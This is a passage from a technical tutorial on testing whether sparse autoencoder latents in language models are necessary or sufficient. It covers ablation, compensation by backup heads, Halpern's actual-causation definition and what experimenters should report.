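Conditional co-ablation avoids most of this by fixing the primary set in advance. With one latent as the primary and the other 86 as candidates, it takes 174 forward passes per prompt: one clean run, one with the primary removed, and two for each candidate. For the three name movers, Gong and colleagues needed 283 passes, not counting the clean run, while a version that measured each pairwise interaction separately needed 567. The pairwise version ranked backups almost as well (92.7% versus 94.1%), so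 interactions among three or more heads added little to the ranking in this circuit.

The saving depends on a good choice of primary. If any one of three latents is enough to produce the answer, removing the first won't make either of the others look more important, because each can still make up for the loss of the other. An experimenter who suspects this can ablate the whole group of similar latents, then restore each one on its own. For a group of ten, this takes 11 runs besides the clean one, whereas testing every combination would take 1,023. Any latent that restores the answer by itself is a member of the OR gate. Finding latents that restore it only in combination would take further runs, and finding backups that were off in the clean run would still require a search of the later layers.

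## Deciding what a necessity test has established

An experimenter may now have four measurements for one latent: its direct effect, its total effect, its total effect with the responding components frozen, and the effect of removing it together with other units. These often differ, but all four can be correct because "the latent is necessary" can mean several things, and each measurement is relevant to a different meaning.

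### Four claims behind one ablation

Suppose an experimenter ablates the latent that fires on "Turkey" in "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The result could be evidence for any of four claims.

| Claim | Measurement that tests it |
|---|---|
| The model fails to answer "Turkish" without the latent | The total effect, with everything downstream free to respond |
| The latent helped to produce "Turkish" in the intact run | The effect of ablating it while any backups and the final normalization scale stay frozen |
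| The latent is enough to produce "Turkish" | The effect of adding it on a prompt that would otherwise get another answer |
| Removing the latent is a reliable way to stop the model answering "Turkish" | The total effect on new prompts and wordings, along with the damage to other answers |

The first claim can be false while the second is true if a backup head compensates for the ablated latent. The first can also be true without the third. For example, if a later neuron activates only when both the Turkey latent and a latent that signals a question about language are active, removing either latent stops the answer, but neither is enough to produce it alone. The fourth claim extends the first to untested prompts.

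Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often claim more than their interventions support. In their example, editing a model's activations changes how often it refuses. This shows that the edit affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks. The same caution applies to a latent's label. Ablating the Turkey latent tests whether the model needs that latent, not whether it needs the concept of Turkey, which it may also represent elsewhere.

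The choice of edit also matters. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers. It lists replacing a component's value with its value on a contrasting prompt as a test of necessity, and separately lists zeroing the component as a way to measure the effect of removing it. The two edits are the same for a latent whose value is zero on the contrasting prompt.

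### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers and lawyers have long used a "but-for" test of causation, which says that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test fails when a second cause would have been enough to produce B. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit it at the same moment, the breakage is *overdetermined*. Either rock was enough, so neither throw passes the test. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was, Suzy's throw *preempts* Billy's. Her throw broke the bottle but fails the test, because Billy's rock would have broken it otherwise.

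*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies these ideas to neural networks and classifies backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption. Two latents in one layer that each give a later neuron enough input would be a case of overdetermination. Mueller says that in a case of preemption, ordinary ablation finds the first cause and misses only the backup, but this is true only if the backup is incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, think it usually is. For example, if a component adds $X$ to a logit and later components restore 70% of it after ablation, the logit still drops by $0.3X$. With a perfect backup, ablating either the first cause or the backup alone would change nothing.

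Mueller concedes that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same output, their effects usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. Chen and colleagues later classified some connections between heads and MLPs as OR gates, but there is no comparable evidence for latents.

Mueller argues that the puzzle applies to logits even though they vary continuously and the puzzle concerns events that either happen or don't. Researchers usually set a threshold and keep only the components above it, which turns a continuous effect back into a yes or no. Redundancy also shrinks continuous effects. If two latents each push a neuron close to its maximum, removing one barely changes the neuron's output.

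Tracing a chain of effects from latent to latent doesn't avoid the problem, because dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking, and ducked because of the boulder, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Similarly, an answer can depend on one latent, and that latent on an earlier one, without the answer depending on the earlier latent.

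Which latents look necessary also depends on the outcome being measured. In the small model Pythia-70M, earlier researchers had found a latent in an attention layer that promotes the next item in a list. Their circuit showed nothing feeding into it, because they had kept only latents that affected the output. Mueller instead used that latent's activation as the outcome and found latents for particular numbers in layer 0, for number sequences in layer 1, and for increasing sequences in layer 2. A latent may therefore be needed for an intermediate step even if ablating it barely changes the final logits.

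### Holding chosen facts fixed

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern has proposed a definition of causation that handles both rock-throwing cases. According to Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if three conditions hold:

1. Both $X = x$ and $\varphi$ actually happened.
2. There is some set of other variables $W$ such that, if they keep the values $w$ they actually had, changing $X$ to some other value $x'$ prevents the outcome: $[X \leftarrow x',\ W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$.
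3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

In the preemption case, we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Given that fact, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. No choice of fixed facts makes Billy's throw a cause. Freezing a backup head at its clean output while ablating a latent applies the same test to a network. This is straightforward because McGrath and colleagues had already treated a model's computation as a causal model of this kind.

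The definition treats overdetermination differently. Halpern considers a forest fire for which either lightning or a dropped match would have been enough. Under the definition, the two together are a cause and each is *part of* that cause, but neither is a cause by itself. This corresponds to finding that ablating two latents together has an effect but ablating either one alone does not.

The verdict can depend on which variables the model of the situation includes. If Halpern adds variables that record whether lightning alone, the match alone or both started the fire, then lightning and the match each become a cause on its own. He regards this as a strength, because including them signals an interest in how the fire came about. For latents, an experimenter who freezes whole layers and one who freezes single neurons may therefore reach different verdicts without either making a mistake.

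Another of Halpern's examples closely resembles erasure. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and take away the antidote, the victim dies, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival. But the antidote only neutralised a threat it had caused. Freezing an eraser has the same flaw. Suppose a latent adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 1 in response. Freezing the neuron at −1 and removing the latent lowers the logit by 1, although the latent made no net difference in the intact run.

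Halpern disregards imagined situations that are less normal than the real one, such as one where an assassin poisons coffee without an antidote in it, which the story says he wouldn't do. This remedy works for the poison, but it seems to threaten the verdict on Suzy, since it is also strange for Billy to throw accurately at an intact bottle and miss. So normality doesn't help an experimenter much to decide what to freeze. The responder's contribution in the intact run is a better guide, because an eraser was already lowering the answer's logit before the ablation and a backup was not.

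### Whether compensation is a confound

Compensation is one of the ways in which ablating a latent affects the output. It isn't a confounder, because a confounder influences both the treatment and the outcome, and here the experimenter decides whether to ablate. The total effect, which includes compensation, is therefore an unbiased measure of what happens when the latent is removed. Someone who wants to delete a behaviour from a model needs to know if a backup restores it, and freezing the backup would give a falsely encouraging result.

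Explaining an answer the model has already given requires a different number. In an example from *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), a lender refuses a woman a loan because of her gender. Changing only her gender doesn't change the outcome, because the credit check then comes into play and her score leads to a refusal. With the credit check held at its actual value, changing her gender gets her the loan. If she asks why the lender refused her, telling her that her gender made no difference would be misleading. Similarly, compensation makes the total effect a misleading measure of what a latent did in the intact run.

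Rushing and Nanda note that a component's "true effect" becomes unclear when later components compensate completely for its ablation. There may be no single true effect. In the earlier invented ledger, ablating the latent lowered the logit by about 0.125, which is the right figure for the effect of removing it. If the final scale and the backup head are frozen but the opposing MLP can still reduce its opposition, the logit falls by 0.55, which is the latent's support minus the opposition it provoked. Freezing the MLP as well gives 0.80, the latent's full support before anything cancelled it. A researcher who reports 0.80 as the latent's contribution to the answer ignores the opposition the latent provoked, which is the same mistake as in the poisoned coffee example.

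If standing erasure explains most compensation, the total effect is a better guide to the intact run than it first appears. A latent whose output a later neuron always cancelled never contributed much, so the small drop reflects its contribution accurately. Ahmad and colleagues defend a version of this view, although many of their components did not oppose the answer in the intact model. Some responders both stop opposing the answer and begin to support it. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B went from a contribution of −2.1 to +3.9 as they pushed the model's main verdict neurons well past their values on the opposite statement. The first 2.1 of that 6.0 change is opposition that disappeared, and the other 3.9 is new support. An experimenter can split any responder's change at zero, and should count only the part above zero as replacing the latent's contribution.

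### Reading the four measurements together

The first four columns of the table below give the drop in the answer's centred logit. "Frozen" means the final scale and every later component that offset the loss keep their clean values. "Joint" means removing the latent together with its suspected partners, which may be other latents in its layer or the components that responded.

| Direct | Total | Frozen | Joint | What the pattern supports | What else could explain it |
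|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Large | Near the sum of the separate falls | The latent contributed, and the answer depends on it on these prompts | Damage unrelated to the latent's supposed concept |
| Large | Small | Large | Large | The latent contributed, and a later component replaced it | The partner gave separate support of its own |
| Large | Small | Large | Small | A later component was already cancelling the latent | Another backup replaced both |
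| Large | Small | Small | Any | Something outside the frozen set restored the loss | An error in the freezing code |
| Near zero | Large | Large | Large | The latent contributed through later components | Unrelated damage, or a disturbance to inner normalization |
| Near zero | Small | Small | Large | The latent belongs to a redundant group | Its partner did all the work |
| Near zero | Small | Small | Small | The tests found no contribution | Idle latent, wrong position, saturated outcome, reconstruction error, or a parallel latent left out of the group |

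The second and third rows differ only in the joint effect. The two toy models from McGrath and colleagues show why. In both, removing the first component with the responder frozen lowers the output by $u$, so the frozen test doesn't distinguish them. Removing both components lowers the output from $u$ to zero if the responder was a backup, but leaves it at zero if the responder was an eraser.

In the second and second-to-last rows, the experimenter should also remove the partner alone. If that lowers the logit as much as removing both, the joint effect is not evidence about the latent.

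An effect should count as "small" only if its whole confidence interval falls within a limit chosen in advance, such as 0.05 logits. Otherwise a noisy experiment would count as evidence of no effect.

The last row leaves the most alternatives open, though researchers are likely to read it as proof that the model doesn't use the latent. An *idle latent* is easy to rule out by checking that its activation was above zero. *Wrong position* is a similar problem. If the latent fires on "Turkey" but the experimenter edits only the last token, the edit subtracts nothing. Guo and colleagues describe the equivalent error for linear probes. A probe that reads only the last position predicts no change from ablating a latent that never fires there, regardless of the ablation's actual effect.

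A *saturated outcome* arises when the experimenter records probability or accuracy. If an answer has a probability of 99.9%, lowering its logit by 2 with the other logits unchanged only reduces the probability to 99.3%. The same reduction in logit lowers a probability of 50% to 12%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that log-probability also flattens out once the right answer is the model's top guess, and they trust the difference between two logits most.

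The *reconstruction error* matters because the standard edit keeps it in place. If the SAE captured only part of the information about Turkey, the rest stays in the error and later components can still read it. One check is to remove everything in the stream along the latent's decoder direction:

$$x' = x - \frac{d \cdot x}{d \cdot d}\, d$$

If this has a large effect where ablating the latent had none, something other than the latent was writing in that direction, possibly the error or other latents whose directions overlap with $d$. Removing the latent together with only the error's component along $d$ would distinguish these two cases. None of these tests detects a copy stored in an unrelated direction, so the last row cannot prove that the model had no use for the information.

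### When importance is heavy-tailed

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a problem for researchers searching for a circuit, who need only know which components are important. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they should still stand out even if self-repair hides much of their effect.

Whether they do depends on how evenly the repair is spread. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the contributions of two latents and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ the fractions that later components restore. The visible drops are $(1-\rho_1)C_1$ and $(1-\rho_2)C_2$, so the first latent still ranks higher only if

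$$\frac{C_1}{C_2} > \frac{1-\rho_2}{1-\rho_1}$$

If repair offsets 70% of each latent's contribution, ablation still ranks the two latents in the right order. If it offsets 90% of the first's and 30% of the second's, the first ranks higher only if it contributes more than seven times as much. Rushing and Nanda found that repair varies greatly between heads. They also list exceptions to their argument. Repair can be complete or excessive on narrow sets of prompts, which many tests of latents use, and uneven repair can misplace borderline components.

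Ablation can greatly understate a component's importance, as it does for the name mover heads in GPT-2 Small. Gong and colleagues found that removing all three reduces the logit difference by only about 11%, because backup heads compensate. Ranking units by their ablation effects could therefore place such heads below less important units whose removal the model does not compensate for.

A further problem with latents is that the top of the ranking may consist of the wrong units. Delisle and Tan found that the latents in GPT-2 that did the most damage when ablated mostly reflected how one dictionary had divided up a dominant direction. A heavy tail of that kind is not evidence that the top latents matter for the behaviour in question.

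The argument was also meant for sorting many components, and it offers little help in deciding whether the model used one particular latent. Mueller adds that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case a search that overlooks redundant units would systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

### States that no input produces

Ablation can put a model into an internal state that no text would produce, and training does not ensure that the model behaves sensibly there. Freezing seems to make the problem worse, because a frozen backup head writes what it would have written with the latent present, while the rest of the stream reflects the latent's absence. Joint ablation removes more of the stream at once.

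The objection is weaker against zeroing a latent than against zeroing a head, and Mueller likewise exempts SAE latents from a general warning against zero ablation.

Guo and colleagues measured how much of an edit along a latent's direction lay outside the variation in their prompts, and found that almost all of a typical steering edit did. Each of their groups contained at most eleven prompts, which can differ from one another in at most ten directions, so other inputs might still produce such a state. But they prove that the activations and outputs on those prompts can't determine what such an edit will do, so observing a latent on natural text is no substitute for intervening on it.

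How serious the problem is also depends on which components process an unusual input. If every later component is frozen, none of them do, and the direct effect is arithmetic on the intact run. If only a few responders are frozen, the free components read a stream that mixes the two runs. *Path patching*, which Rushing and Nanda recommend, limits this by letting the edit reach only one chosen component while the others keep reading the clean stream. Heimersheim and Nanda note that it can also distinguish a component that passes a signal on from one that only amplifies or dampens a signal that reaches the output directly.

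An experimenter can also check whether the result holds under a different intervention. Ahmad and colleagues replaced their swaps with an unrelated, learned perturbation of the weights' singular values and found that the same downstream directions responded, which makes it less likely that the responses were peculiar to one kind of edit. They saw the same response in the base versions of their models, before instruction tuning, but they studied only one task and no latents. For a latent, comparable checks would be removing a tenth of its activation or setting it to its value on a closely matched prompt. If different components respond to these changes than to the full ablation, the frozen result is weak evidence about the intact run.

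This weakens explanations of how the intact model reached its answer, and researchers most need the frozen and joint results when they offer such explanations. It doesn't undermine the claim that the model fails without the latent, because that claim is about the edited model.

### Sufficiency tests

To test whether a latent is enough to produce a behaviour, the experimenter starts from a prompt where the behaviour is absent. On "In France, people commonly speak", one could add the Turkey latent at its normal activation and see whether "Turkish" overtakes "French". If it doesn't, the France latent may be keeping "French" ahead, so a fairer test would also remove that latent. A positive result would then mean that the swap is enough, given everything the France and Turkey sentences share. Both sentences already lead to the name of a language, so the experiment wouldn't show that the Turkey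 latent makes a model talk about languages.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate another limit with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and promotes "Prize". When the prompt is replaced with random words, restoring the neuron's clean output brings back "Prize", but restoring only the head's output or only the embedding of "Peace" has no effect. The neuron passes because its clean output already reflects the earlier steps. A late latent can pass a sufficiency test for the same reason, even when the model did most of the computation earlier.

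The test can also succeed for the wrong reason. On the corrupted prompt, the model usually assigns a high probability to the wrong answer, so an edit that damages the model indiscriminately will lower that answer's logit and raise the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately. Even a real rise in the right answer's logit may not reflect how the model normally works. Ahmad and colleagues point to a dispute over whether patching part of an activation can work through parallel pathways that are normally dormant. If it can, adding a latent may produce a behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

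Mueller recommends combining the two kinds of test, and counting a unit as a cause if either ablating it weakens the behaviour or injecting a high activation produces it. This rule is good for listing candidates, because injection can find members of an OR gate that single ablations miss. But passing either test does not show that the model used a latent on a given prompt, because a latent that was off for that prompt contributed nothing, even if turning it on would produce the behaviour.

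### Removing a behaviour reliably

A large total effect on one set of prompts does not show whether the latent matters on most examples of the behaviour, or whether removing it also damages everything else. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied both questions in circuits for six tasks in five models. To measure necessity, they took the accuracy lost by removing a circuit, subtracted the accuracy lost by removing a random set of the same size and composition, and divided the result by the intact model's accuracy.

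Circuits made of heads and whole MLPs were mostly necessary by this measure. With one method of finding circuits, the task's shared circuit contained a median of 88.6% of the components that mattered on a single example. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing a different task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific, but under the first method the shared circuit contained a median of only 3.9% of the neurons that mattered on each example. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits built from latent-like units aren't both necessary and specific either. Random controls alone would not have revealed the lack of specificity, so an ablated latent also needs testing on unrelated tasks.

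The result should also hold with a different SAE. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a test of this for image encoders. The test ablates a latent in one SAE, ablates the closest match in an SAE trained from a different random start, and compares the two changes in the encoder's output. The second ablation counts as reproducing the first if the difference between the changes is at most 25% of the size of the first change. Failing the test doesn't always discredit the original finding, because the second SAE may have split the latent into several, leaving no single match.

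### What to report

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the quantity they are estimating, the kind of intervention they used, and which explanations their evidence can't tell apart. For a latent, that comes to a short list:

- which of the four claims the experiment tests;
- the SAE and layer, the token positions edited, the replacement value, and whether the reconstruction error stayed in place;
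- the prompts, the answer token and the outcome measure, with the spread across prompts as well as the average;
- the direct, total, frozen and joint effects, with a list of the frozen components and what each contributed in the intact run;
- the results for matched controls, and the limit below which an effect counts as small;
- for claims about reliable removal, the results on new prompts, on unrelated tasks and with a second SAE;
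- the alternative explanations that remain.
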